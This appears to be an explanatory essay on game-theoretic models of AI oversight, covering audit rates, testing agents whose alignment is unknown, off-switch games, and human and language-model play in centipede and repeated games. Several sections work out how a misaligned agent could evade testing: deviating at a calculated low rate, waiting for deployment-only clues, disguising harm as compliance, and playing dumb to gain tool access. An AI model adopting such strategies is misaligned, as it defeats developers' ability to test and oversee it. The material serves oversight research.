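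In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits to a strategy first and the other observes that commitment before acting. Security agencies use such models to schedule patrols, for example at Los Angeles airport and for US air marshals. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose applying them to AI oversight. A defender with limited resources commits to a random pattern of inspections, and an attacker observes the pattern and chooses where to strike. The proposed uses are checking human feedback for manipulated training data, dividing reviewers among areas such as coding and medicine, and assigning models to tasks.

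Their paper is a research proposal and reports no experiments. It is mainly about people and institutions, such as annotators who might corrupt training data, and deliberately avoids treating the AI model as the strategic player. The audit game does treat the model as a strategic player, so it also requires that the agent respond to the audit rate.

The audit game can include limited resources if the agent has a second task. Suppose an undetected violation gives the agent a payoff of 2 in one task and 6 in the other, and a detected violation gives it −6 in either. Deterrence then requires audit rates above 2/8 = 25% in the first task and above 6/12 = 50% in the second. A developer that can audit one task each day has enough capacity, because the rates add up to only 75%. If an undetected violation in the second task gave the agent 30, that task would need a rate above 30/36, or about 83%,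 and one audit a day would no longer deter violations in both.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker will rarely know the full inspection pattern and that the payoffs are hard to estimate. In the audit game, auditing too little hurts the developer far more than auditing too much. A developer that audits 30% of tasks when 26% would do loses 0.04. If it audits only 24%, a violation is worth 0.08 to the agent, so the agent exceeds its scope every time and the developer's expected payoff is −8.32. A developer that is unsure of the agent's payoffs, or of how accurately the agent perceives the audit rate, should therefore set that rate well above the calculated minimum.

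## What if the agent's goals, or the stage of the game, are unknown?

Extra audits can make up for small errors in a developer's estimate of the agent's payoffs, but the developer may not even know whether the agent shares its goals. John Harsanyi showed in the 1960s how to analyse such games. A chance move at the start selects the agent's *type*, which fixes its payoffs. The agent learns its type, but the developer does not. As Wängberg and colleagues explain, this replaces uncertainty about the rules with a chance move whose probabilities both players know. The developer's ignorance then becomes an ordinary information set with one point for each type.

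Suppose approving an agent is worth 10 to the developer if the agent is *aligned*, meaning that it pursues the developer's goals, and −50 if it is misaligned. Refusing is worth 0. If the developer believes the agent is aligned with probability *p*, it expects 10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 60*p* − 50 from approval, so it approves if *p* is above 5/6. With a prior belief of 0.8, it expects −2 from approval, so it refuses even though it thinks the agent is probably aligned.

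A test can change this decision. Suppose all aligned agents pass and half of the misaligned ones do. Out of 100 agents, 80 aligned and 10 misaligned agents pass, so the developer believes an agent that passes is aligned with probability 8/9, and approves it. Approving those 90 agents yields 80 × 10 − 10 × 50 = 300, or an average of 3 for each of the 100 agents tested. Without the test, the developer would approve no agents, so the test is worth 3 per agent.

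| Misaligned agents that pass | Belief after a pass | Developer's decision after a pass | Value of the test per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Approve | 8 |
| 50% | 8/9 | Approve | 3 |
| 80% | 5/6 | Indifferent | 0 |
| All | 0.8 | Refuse | 0 |

The developer learns nothing from the test if aligned and misaligned agents pass at the same rate, whether all of them pass or only half. In this example, the prior odds that the agent is aligned are 4 to 1 and approval requires odds above 5 to 1, so a pass must be more than 1.25 times as likely for an aligned agent as for a misaligned one.

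A misaligned agent that wants approval and recognises the test has an incentive to behave as an aligned agent would. A pass rate of 50% is therefore plausible only if misaligned agents cannot imitate aligned ones, would lose something by doing so, or do not know they are being tested.

### When imitation is costly

In a *signalling game*, one player knows its type and sends a message, and the other sees the message but not the type before it acts. The usual solution is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, list its requirements:

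- The receiver has a belief about the sender's type after every possible message, and chooses its best action given that belief.
- Each type of sender chooses its best message given how the receiver would respond.
- The receiver's belief follows from Bayes' rule after any message that some type actually sends.

In an invented example, an agent can volunteer for a long probation before the developer decides. Either type gets 4 from approval and 0 from refusal. Probation lowers an aligned agent's payoff by 1 because it takes time, and a misaligned agent's by 5 because that agent has to work against its own goals throughout. The developer's payoffs and prior of 0.8 are the same as before.

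| Agent's type | No probation, approved | No probation, refused | Probation, approved | Probation, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 4 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Misaligned | 4 | 0 | −1 | −5 |

In one equilibrium, aligned agents volunteer and misaligned agents do not. The developer approves exactly the volunteers and gets 8 on average. In another equilibrium, nobody volunteers and the developer refuses everybody. The developer would refuse a volunteer too, because it would take volunteering as a sign of misalignment. Bayes' rule doesn't exclude this belief, because no type volunteers in this equilibrium.

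Forward induction does exclude it. Under EFR with types, a player who observes a choice that would be irrational for the type it had in mind switches, if possible, to a type for which the choice is rational (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2021, *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*). Here, volunteering gives a misaligned agent at most −1, while not volunteering gives it at least 0, so round 1 removes volunteering for that type. In round 2, the developer concludes that a volunteer is aligned and approves it. It also refuses agents that do not volunteer, because at most 80% of them can be aligned. In round 3, aligned agents volunteer, and only the first equilibrium's outcome remains. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps used a similar argument in their *intuitive criterion*, which discards equilibria that depend on implausible beliefs of this kind.

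Backward rationalizability doesn't exclude the refusal. A developer that expects nobody to volunteer may suppose that a misaligned agent volunteered by accident.

The forward-induction argument works only if probation is worse for a misaligned agent than refusal, even when approval follows. If probation lowers that agent's payoff by only 2, volunteering can be worthwhile for both types. In one equilibrium, all aligned agents and 80% of misaligned ones volunteer, and the developer approves half of the volunteers. The probability that a volunteer is aligned is then 5/6, so the developer expects 0 from approving and gains nothing from the probation.

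### Off-switch games with private information

The agent has the private information in the approval problem, but the human has it in the off-switch game, because only the human knows how good the robot's proposed action is. Three later models change what the human knows or how reliably the human decides.

Wängberg and colleagues model a human who sometimes chooses wrongly as one of two rational types. One type wants what is good for the human, as the robot does, and the other wants the exact opposite. The robot doesn't know which type it faces, but it can calculate the value of waiting from five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's reliability in each case.

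Suppose again that the action is worth 10 or −6 with equal probability, so acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human allows a share *g* of good actions and a share *b* of bad ones, waiting is worth 5*g* − 3*b*. If the human stops every bad action, waiting is better as long as the human stops fewer than 60% of the good ones. If the human allows every good action, waiting is better as long as the human stops any bad ones. The human's overall error rate is therefore not enough to predict whether the robot will defer.

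Benavoli and colleagues object that it is counterintuitive to model an irrational human as someone who minimises their own utility. This causes no problem when the human has only two options, because the robot needs only the probability of each choice. With three options, a mistaken choice might not be the worst one, so the model would no longer cover every kind of error.

In their own model, the human is the sender and gives the robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot uses these to estimate the human's preferences, then implements a new option, keeps the old one or defers. The human may choose wrongly when two options are nearly equally good. As in the original game, deferring to a human who makes no such errors is never worse than the alternatives. If the human can err, the robot defers only when it is uncertain, and not always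 then.

The human normally has no reason to lie to the robot, since the robot is trying to maximise the human's payoff. A misaligned agent in the approval problem does have a reason to lie, so these results don't show that a developer can trust what an agent reports about itself.

Benavoli and colleagues also add a cost of communication. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because asking incurs that cost and cannot change the decision. In 1,000 simulations with 30 comparisons each, a robot that used a single best estimate of the human's preferences also never deferred. Robots using three methods that tracked uncertainty, with varying accuracy, all deferred sometimes and made fairly similar decisions.

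In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, the best joint plan has the assistant run some code without asking, even though the human is rational and both players get the same payoff. Legacy code is worth 3 on the old operating system and −1 on the new one. Modern code is worth −5 on the old system and 5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, a human with the old system has to refuse because the code might be modern, so the pair misses the 3 from legacy code. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking, the pair gains that 3 but occasionally loses 1.

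In another of their examples, a better-informed human receives fewer questions. The assistant sees whether the code is type A or B, and the human sees the operating system's version. All six combinations of type and version are equally likely, and refusing is worth 0.

| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask and for the human to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the whole version number, the best plan is for the assistant to run code A without asking and ask only about code B, which raises the average to 4/3. Always asking would then give only 7/6, because a human with version 1.0 would refuse code A in case it was code B.

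Communication can remove the problem. If the assistant can describe everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers. In the file-deletion example, it would only have to say which kind of code it has. The human could then allow the code exactly when it is compatible, for an average payoff of 2 instead of 7/4. Partial communication is less reliable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing one additional message changes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting. A developer that treated every act without permission as proof of misalignment would therefore sometimes be wrong.

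### When the agent cannot tell a test from deployment

A test can also be informative if the agent doesn't know it is a test. Suppose a misaligned agent faces *N* tests, followed by deployment if it passes them all. Every task looks the same, and the agent cannot remember earlier ones, a condition game theorists call *imperfect recall*. A developer could create this condition by running copies of the agent from the same starting state. The agent gains only if it complies in all the tests and then deviates in deployment.

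All the tasks belong to a single information set, so the agent must deviate with the same probability *d* in each. Its chance of success is (1 − *d*)^*N* × *d*. Raising *d* makes the agent more likely to deviate in deployment but also more likely to fail a test. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − *d* = *Nd*, so the best choice is *d* = 1/(*N* + 1).

| Number of tests | Chance of deviating in each task | Chance of passing every test | Chance of passing and then deviating |
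|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 10% | 38.7% | 3.9% |
| 99 | 1% | 37.0% | 0.37% |

With one test, half of the misaligned agents pass, as in the earlier example, so a pass raises the developer's belief that the agent is aligned from 0.8 to 8/9 (about 0.89). More tests hardly raise it further, because the pass rate for misaligned agents never falls below about 37%, which keeps the developer's belief from exceeding about 0.92. The main benefit of more tests is that a misaligned agent that passes them behaves better afterwards.

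*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to a hypothetical coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. A misaligned assistant that inserted security flaws in a fixed 1% of tasks would almost certainly fail at least one test. If the developer initially thought misalignment was 50% likely, a clean test record would lower that probability to less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant would insert flaws in only about 0.1% of tasks. It would then pass all the tests about 37% of the time and insert ten flaws on average after passing. The developer should therefore still consider an assistant with a clean record about 27% likely to be misaligned.

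### Planning without memory

A player with perfect recall can do equally well by drawing a complete plan at the start or by randomising separately at each decision. Under imperfect recall, the two methods can give different results. Suppose an agent without memory faces one test before deployment. A coin toss at the start can select only "always comply", which never deviates in deployment, or "always deviate", which fails the test, so the agent never succeeds. If it tosses a new coin for each task, it passes the test and then deviates in deployment a quarter of the time.

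It is also unclear how the agent should reason once it faces a task. Suppose it plans to deviate with probability 1/2. It always reaches the test but reaches deployment only half the time, so it could reasonably assign probability 2/3 to the test and 1/3 to deployment. Deviating now succeeds only if this is deployment, which has probability 1/3. Complying now succeeds only if this is the test and the agent deviates later, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The two options are equally good, so the agent has no reason to abandon its plan.

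That calculation changes the present choice and holds the other one fixed. But the agent might reason that whatever it decides now, it will also decide in the other task, because the two situations are identical to it. With the same beliefs, it would then choose *d* to maximise

2/3 × (1 − *d*)*d* + 1/3 × *d*,

which gives *d* = 3/4. Judged from the start, this is a mistake, because it lowers the chance of success from 1/4 to 3/16. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, trace this kind of conflict to Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's work on a driver who cannot remember which exits he has passed. They assume that the agent forms beliefs and evaluates choices in one of the ways that avoid it. They also note that a developer might be able to give an agent an inconsistent way of reasoning on purpose.

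The definitions of EFR and backward rationalizability used so far are for players that remember what they knew and did, so they don't apply directly to an agent without memory. The results in the table therefore concern either equilibrium or the agent's best plan against a fixed testing policy.

### What complying is worth to a misaligned agent

The formula 1/(*N* + 1) assumes that a misaligned agent is indifferent between complying in deployment and never being deployed. In the model of Chen and colleagues, complying in deployment gives it −1, deviating gives it *R*, and staying undeployed gives it 0. It then complies in each task with probability

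*N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

If *R* is very large, this is close to *N*/(*N* + 1), so the agent deviates with probability close to 1/(*N* + 1), as before. If *R* is 1 and there are nine tests, the agent complies only 45% of the time, so it passes all nine less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 39% when it loses nothing by complying. Testing can therefore screen out nearly all misaligned agents, but only if they would rather stay undeployed than comply.

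The opposite happens if a misaligned agent gains something from compliant deployment. Let that gain be a share *u* of its gain from deviating. The agent never deviates if *u* is at least 1/(*N* + 1). With nine tests, a tenth of the gain from deviating is enough. The tests no longer distinguish the types, but the misaligned agent does what the developer wants.

### Whether the developer follows its own testing policy

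Suppose the developer gets 10 if the deployed agent complies and −50 if it deviates, and the misaligned agent is again indifferent between complying and staying undeployed. With one test, a misaligned agent that reaches deployment is worth −20 to the developer on average. With nine tests, it deviates 10% of the time and is worth 10 × 0.9 − 50 × 0.1 = 4. The developer's expected payoff across both types of agent is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.387 × 4, or about 8.3, which is more than the 8 it would get by approving every aligned agent and no misaligned ones.

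But the developer now has a reason to deploy agents that fail, because it still expects a payoff of 4 from each even though it knows they are misaligned. If agents anticipate this, failing no longer deters them, and they deviate every time. The developer therefore has to commit to refusing agents it would like to deploy. Chen and colleagues prove that, without commitment, no equilibrium gives the developer more than it would get from approving only the aligned agents. In this example, the developer gets that payoff with five tests. A misaligned agent then complies with probability 5/6, which makes the developer indifferent about deploying it and therefore willing to refuse it after a failure.

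If the developer chooses the number of tests at random, even an agent that remembers its past can be unsure whether it is in a test. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and complying in deployment is at least slightly bad for a misaligned agent. The misaligned agent then deviates in the first task, which is deployment only 10% of the time. The developer's expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 = 7.

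This policy sometimes requires the developer to deploy an agent without any test, even though it expects −2 from doing so. Without a commitment, it would refuse. Chen and colleagues show by backward induction that this problem undermines every such scheme with a known maximum number of tests. After the maximum number, an agent that remembers them all knows that the next task is real, so a misaligned agent deviates. The developer therefore deploys the agent at that point only if it would have done so without any tests. The same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the start. Tests are therefore useless in equilibrium if the agent has perfect recall and the developer cannot commit, but they still help if the agent's recall is imperfect.

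### Clues about deployment

Real tests are rarely identical to deployment. Kovařík and colleagues discuss an agent that sometimes finds unmistakable evidence of whether it is in a test or in deployment. Suppose a share *Q* of real tasks contains such evidence and no test does. A misaligned agent that deviates only when it sees such evidence will pass every test and succeed with probability *Q* in deployment.

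For an agent that gains nothing from complying, waiting for evidence is the best plan if *Q* is at least 1/(*N* + 1). With nine tests, one recognisable real task in ten is enough. The agent's chance of success is then 10% instead of 3.9%, and the developer never catches it in testing. More tests make matters worse in one respect, because they lower this threshold.

Weaker clues undermine testing less. Chen and colleagues prove that many tests screen out nearly all misaligned agents if every clue the agent might see also appears in tests with a probability above some fixed minimum. This again assumes that the agent would rather stay undeployed than comply. A developer should therefore look for features found only in deployment and either copy them into the tests or remove them from real tasks. The developer must also be able to recognise a deviation. If the agent can do harm in a way that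 looks like compliance, it will do so in both tests and deployment, and no number of tests will reveal it.

### A reputation for rolling back

An agent can also be uncertain about the developer. In the repeated review game, the developer could not deter violations when both players knew which round was the last. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and independently Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed in 1982 that a little doubt about the stronger player's payoffs can restore deterrence in games of this kind.

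Suppose a new agent arrives in each round, sees the whole record and cares only about its own round. All rounds have equal weight. As before, compliance gives (1,5), a tolerated violation (2,2) and a rollback (0,0). The agents assign probability *p* to the developer being *strict*, meaning that it always rolls back violations. Otherwise, it is *ordinary* and has the payoffs above.

In the last round, an ordinary developer tolerates a violation, so a rollback has probability *p*. As in Rosenthal's analysis, the agent complies if *p* is above 1/2.

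With two rounds left, an ordinary developer that tolerates a violation reveals its type. The next agent then also exceeds its scope, and the developer gets 2 + 2 = 4. If the developer rolls back and the next agent complies, it gets 0 + 5 = 5. It would therefore like to imitate a strict developer. What it does depends on *p*:

- If *p* is above 1/2, it always rolls back. The next agent learns nothing from the rollback and complies.
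- If *p* is below 1/2, it cannot always roll back in equilibrium, because the next agent's belief would stay at *p* and that agent would exceed its scope anyway. It cannot always tolerate either, because a rollback would then prove that the developer was strict, which would make a rollback worthwhile.

When *p* is below 1/2, the ordinary developer therefore randomises so that a rollback raises the next agent's belief to exactly 1/2. At that belief, the next agent is indifferent, and it complies with probability 2/3, which makes the developer indifferent too. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a rollback is *p* divided by the total probability of a rollback, so this total must be 2*p*. The current agent complies if it expects a rollback with probability above 1/2, so it complies when *p* is above 1/4.

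The same reasoning works for earlier rounds. With three rounds left, a rollback has to raise the belief to 1/4, so its total probability is 4*p* and the agent complies if *p* is above 1/8. Each additional round halves the required belief, so with five rounds left it is 1/32, or about 3%.

In a game with 20 rounds and a belief of 4%, the first 16 agents therefore comply. An ordinary developer gets 16 × 5 = 80 from them and expects another 8 from the last four rounds, for an expected total of 88, compared with 40 if every agent committed a violation. It rolls nothing back in the first 16 rounds because there are no violations.

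Deterrence fails near the end of the game. With four rounds left, the required belief is 1/16, so an agent with a belief of 4% exceeds its scope. The result also depends on which unusual type of developer the agents consider possible. A small chance that the developer tolerates everything would not deter any of them. If the same agent stays for the whole game, it may exceed its scope early to find out which type of developer it faces, so the thresholds above no longer apply directly.

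A developer can use this result as long as the agents think there is a small chance that it has a rollback mechanism it can never override, even if it has none. But if the developer tolerates a single violation, the agents learn that no such mechanism exists, and the developer then faces violations in every remaining round.

### Small disagreements about payoffs

Using types requires both players to agree on which payoffs are possible, even if they assign different probabilities to them. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that even a slight failure of this agreement can change EFR's predictions abruptly. The following invented game has the same structure as their main example. The agent either submits its work or requests access to a new tool. If the agent requests access, the developer refuses or grants it. If the developer grants it, the agent uses the tool either for its own purposes or only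 for the task.

| Course of play | Agent | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Submit | 2 | 3 |
| Request, developer refuses | 0 | 1 |
| Request, developer grants, agent uses the tool for its own purposes | 2 | 0 |
| Request, developer grants, agent uses the tool only for the task | 1 | 4 |

An agent with access uses the tool for its own purposes, because it then gets 2 instead of 1. The developer therefore refuses requests, and the agent submits. Extensive-form rationalizability (EFR) gives the same result. A request makes sense only if the agent is certain that it will get access and plans to use the tool for its own purposes, so the developer refuses it.

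Now suppose the developer is certain that submitting is worth 2.01 to the agent and that both players know this. In fact, submitting is worth 1.99, and the agent knows the developer is wrong. The developer believes that no rational agent would make a request, since a request brings at most 2. If the agent makes one anyway, EFR allows the developer to believe anything about the agent, including that it will irrationally use the tool only for the task. If the developer believes that, it grants access. The agent may anticipate this and make the request, because 2 is better than 1.99.

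EFR now allows three outcomes: the agent submits, the developer refuses a request, or the agent gets access and uses the tool for its own purposes. All three remain possible however close the two numbers are to 2. The agent gains almost nothing from a successful request, but the developer's payoff falls from 3 to 0. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin describe such an agent as playing dumb, since it benefits from looking irrational.

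Backward rationalizability still predicts that the agent submits. It requires the developer to expect a rational choice at the last move, whatever the developer thinks of the request, so the developer refuses. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove in general that small disagreements of this kind don't add strategies to backward rationalizability's predictions. Their example also shows that when the players disagree about which payoffs are possible, EFR can allow outcomes that backward rationalizability excludes.

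The starting game has a relevant tie because submitting and a successful request are both worth 2 to the agent. If submitting were worth 1.8 or 2.2 instead, an error of 0.01 would not change the outcome. But an analyst who knows the payoffs only approximately may not be able to rule out such a tie.

Ordinary doubt does not have this effect. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that EFR is robust to small changes in the players' initial beliefs, as long as they agree on which payoffs are possible. Suppose the developer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that submitting is worth only 1.99 to the agent. When the developer receives a request, it can attribute the request to an agent with that payoff, which would use the tool for its own purposes, so the developer refuses.

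A developer could try to protect itself by considering every goal an agent might have, but forward induction would then add nothing to its predictions. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that if every strategy is the best one for some possible type, EFR and backward rationalizability make the same predictions, because every move can be explained. In the permission game, the developer could attribute a request to an agent that simply likes trials and would withdraw from one, so it would no longer have to conclude that the agent plans to apply for full deployment.

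## Do people and AI systems play as these concepts predict?

Backward induction and EFR assume that players rank outcomes by the stated payoffs, look ahead to later moves and expect their opponents to choose rationally. Economists have tested these assumptions on people for decades, and researchers now run similar games with language models. Most of the games test several assumptions at once, so when a prediction fails, that alone doesn't show which assumption was wrong.

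### The centipede game as an experiment

In most experiments with the centipede game, the money at stake grows each time a player passes instead of stopping. The table shows the dollar amounts that Levitt, List and Sadoff offered to pairs of chess players in *Checkmate* (2009).

| Move | Who may stop | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Second player | 2 | 8 |
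| 3 | First player | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | Second player | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | First player | 64 | 16 |
| 6 | Second player | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody stops | – | 256 | 64 |

At move 6, the second player gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, so it stops. The first player therefore prefers to stop at move 5, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier move back to move 1. The game ends there with $4 and $1, although each player would have received 64 times as much if both had passed at every move.

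This prediction can fail if players slightly doubt that their opponent will stop. Suppose the first player thinks the second will pass at move 2 with probability *q*. Passing at move 1 and stopping at move 3 is then worth 2(1 − *q*) + 16*q*, which exceeds the 4 from stopping at move 1 if *q* is above 1/7. The same threshold applies at every later move except the last.

### Students and chess players

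McKelvey and Palfrey ran the first experiment of this kind, with smaller sums, in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). In a four-move version described by Caltech, the first player can take 40 cents at once, and the second can take $3.20 at the last move. According to EconPort, the first player stopped immediately in 7% of four-move games, 1% of six-move games and 15% of games with higher payoffs. In a later replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), people played ten rounds and moved toward the predicted outcome somewhat faster.

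McKelvey and Palfrey proposed that players suspect that a small share of their opponents are altruists who like to pass. A selfish player then has a reason to pass early on and becomes more likely to stop as the pile grows. Similarly, a developer that isn't strict can deter violations in the review game because agents think it might be strict.

Chess players should be unusually good at reasoning backwards. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) tested highly ranked players in *Field centipedes*, and 69% stopped at the first move, including every Grandmaster who had the chance. But when Levitt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 206 players at two American tournaments, only 3.9% of first players stopped at the first move, and none of the sixteen Grandmasters among them did. Those who passed earned $44.85 on average, so passing was the right choice against these opponents.

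Levitt and colleagues suggest that chess players are used to cooperating, since they sometimes agree on draws or share prize money. But Palacios-Huerta and Volij also studied chess players, so this habit alone doesn't explain the different results. The players in the two studies may have expected different things of their opponents. Palacios-Huerta and Volij also found that students played closer to immediate stopping when they faced chess players. With a threshold of 1/7, a modest difference in expectations can make equally capable players behave in opposite ways.

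To measure foresight separately, Levitt and colleagues had the same people play a race to 100, in which neither generosity nor doubt about the opponent affects the best move. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who reaches 90 can always win, because the opponent must then leave a total between 91 and 99. The same is true of 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the second player can force a win from the start.

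In 57.3% of pairs, one player took control at a total of 10 and kept it. When players could add any number up to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on, and only 12.6% of pairs solved the game at the first opportunity. So even experts at looking ahead may fail to do so when the pattern is unfamiliar.

Fifteen players made no mistake in either race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none of those ten stopped on the first move. This is better evidence than either study's overall stopping rate, because it compares the same people in both kinds of game. It shows that players may pass in the centipede game even if they can reason backwards.

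### Rival explanations

If limited foresight doesn't fully explain how players behave, they may also care about the other player or be unsure what the other will choose. These three explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| Limited depth of reasoning | Better backward reasoners stop earlier | The fifteen perfect reasoners did not |
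| Concern for others | Some players pass even at the last move, at their own expense | 37% of the chess players who reached move 6 passed, giving up $64 |
| Doubt about the opponent's rationality or goals | Selfish players pass early but stop at the last move, and play depends on who the opponent is | Students stopped earlier against chess players |

These explanations can be true together. If more than a third of second players are generous enough to pass at move 6, a selfish first player with perfect foresight should depart from backward induction and pass at move 5.

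*Level-k* models describe one form of limited depth. A level-1 player expects opponents to follow a simple rule, such as choosing at random, a level-2 player expects level-1 opponents, and so on. Schipper and Zhou (2024), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, let players revise these expectations during a game. After each move, a player assumes the opponent has the highest level below its own that fits the moves so far. EFR explains surprising moves in a similar way, so evidence that people reason only a few steps ahead does not show that they ignore earlier moves.

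A limited-depth model also helps explain why people's play depends on how an experimenter asks for their choices. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, had participants play six centipede games move by move, by writing down a full strategy, or by choosing a reduced strategy. Standard theory predicts no difference, but people stopped later when they chose reduced strategies.

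A player with three chances to stop has four reduced strategies: stop at the first, second or third chance, or never. A player who picks one of these at random stops at the first chance a quarter of the time. A player who decides at random at each move, or picks one of the eight full strategies at random, stops there half the time. Someone who expects a random opponent therefore expects more passing when both choose reduced strategies, and should pass for longer. As predicted, players passed for longer with reduced strategies in all six games, and play with full strategies matched move-by-move play in five of them.

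A developer that wants to know how an agent would respond to a refusal or an audit could ask it for a plan in advance. If agents resemble people in this respect, the developer should ask what the agent would do at every point, or run the process step by step, rather than have it choose from a short list of plans.

### Do people use forward induction?

*Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?* (Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge, 2016) tested whether people learn from a surprising earlier move. Fifty students each played 48 games against a computer, in which trapdoors steered a marble into bins worth different amounts to each side. Participants were told that the computer always played a best response to some plan it attributed to them, and that it didn't learn from earlier games. They therefore didn't have to guess whether the computer was rational, and the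 experiment tested whether they used this information.

One of the games was Reny's. The computer's role matched the agent's in the permission game, and the participant's role matched the developer's. When the participant stops, that corresponds to refusing a request, and when the participant continues, that corresponds to opening a trial. The table compares what the participant would do under each concept in this game and two others.

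| Game | What the computer has given up | Backward induction | EFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reny's game | 3, more than the 2 it could get by stopping later | Stop | Continue |
| Centipede version | 2, less than the 3 it could get by stopping later | Stop | Stop |
| Reny's game without the first move | Nothing | Stop | Stop |

The choices fit EFR in one comparison, but forward induction probably doesn't explain them. Of the 50 participants, 42 continued at least as often in Reny's game as in the centipede version. But only six continued more often in Reny's game than in its shortened version, while 24 continued more often in the shortened version. There, the computer had given up nothing, so forward induction gave participants no reason to continue.

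Ghosh and colleagues offer another explanation for the first comparison. In Reny's game, the computer can later choose between a sure payoff of 2 and a gamble that might bring 4. In the centipede version, the sure payoff is 3, which makes the gamble less attractive. Participants may have predicted the computer's next move from these options without considering what it had given up.

In *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?*, Ghosh, Heifetz and colleagues (2017) removed this difference by making the two games identical after the computer's first move. The games then differed only in the payoff the computer had given up. Fifty new participants were still significantly more likely to stop in the centipede version, as EFR predicts. But a minority of participants produced this effect. Fourteen stopped noticeably more often in the centipede version,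 5 did the reverse, and 31 behaved much the same in both.

Backward induction predicted play no better. In the shortened game, where both concepts predict that the participant will stop, only 13 people stopped in more than half of their rounds. When the researchers asked participants about their reasoning, 40 described taking a risk themselves and 39 attributed risk-taking to the computer. The increase in the computer's highest prize from 4 to 6 may have encouraged this.

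These results suggest that a human reviewer might open a trial when EFR prescribes it, but for a different reason. The reviewer may just hope that the trial goes well, and would then also open one when the request gives no information about the agent's plans. The participants were students playing for a few euros, not trained safety reviewers, but the same comparison would work with real reviewers. They could assess identical requests, some from agents that had a good alternative and some from agents that had none.

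### Language models in the centipede game

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models in a six-move centipede game. The pile starts at 40 units and grows by 40 with each pass, and a player who stops gets three quarters of it. If nobody stops, both players get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other. Backward induction predicts that the first player will stop immediately in both versions.

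The models had to answer without reasoning first. Each prompt described one decision and asked for a letter that stood for stopping or passing. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to stopping. Some prompts cast the model as a participant, and others cast it as an expert predicting what a participant would do.

Play varied greatly between models, and less with the ending or the type of prompt. At most moves, GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B almost always stopped. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with equal shares, while GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, always stopped from the third move on.

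The models that came closest to backward induction didn't necessarily understand the game. GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B scored below 23% on a test of the rules, while most of the eight models scored above 97%. A model can therefore make the predicted move without the foresight that backward induction requires.

Saponara and colleagues also told the models how much weight to give the other player's payoff, using values that earlier researchers had measured in people. Models with more generous instructions generally stopped less often. The instructions reduced the models' average error in matching human choices by 25% in the version that ends with nothing and 36% in the other. Even so, choosing by coin toss at every move matched human play in the first version better than all but two of the models did.

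These results are mainly evidence about the ranking of outcomes. The payoffs in the prompt stayed the same, but a short instruction changed how the models acted on them. The results provide little evidence about agents that reason before acting, and they come from older models. GPT-6 Astra has superseded the GPT models in the study, and Meta has replaced Llama 3.3, another of the eight models tested.

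### The last round of a repeated game

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The most relevant results come from ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds and the full history, and used neutral letters for the two moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0.

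| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% |

Backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round. Round 10, the last, tests only how a player ranks the outcomes, because no rounds follow it and defecting earns more points whatever the opponent does. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in that round anyway, so the points in the prompt did not fully capture the preferences behind its choices. People also cooperate in the last round, typically 10–20% of the time.

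Gemini 3 Pro made the choice that maximized its stated points in round 10 but cooperated more than half the time in round 9. This does not necessarily show a lack of foresight, because cooperating through round 9 can earn more points if the opponent is likely to return cooperation. Affonso compares this pattern to the reputation models of Kreps and his co-authors, in which selfish players cooperate until near the end.

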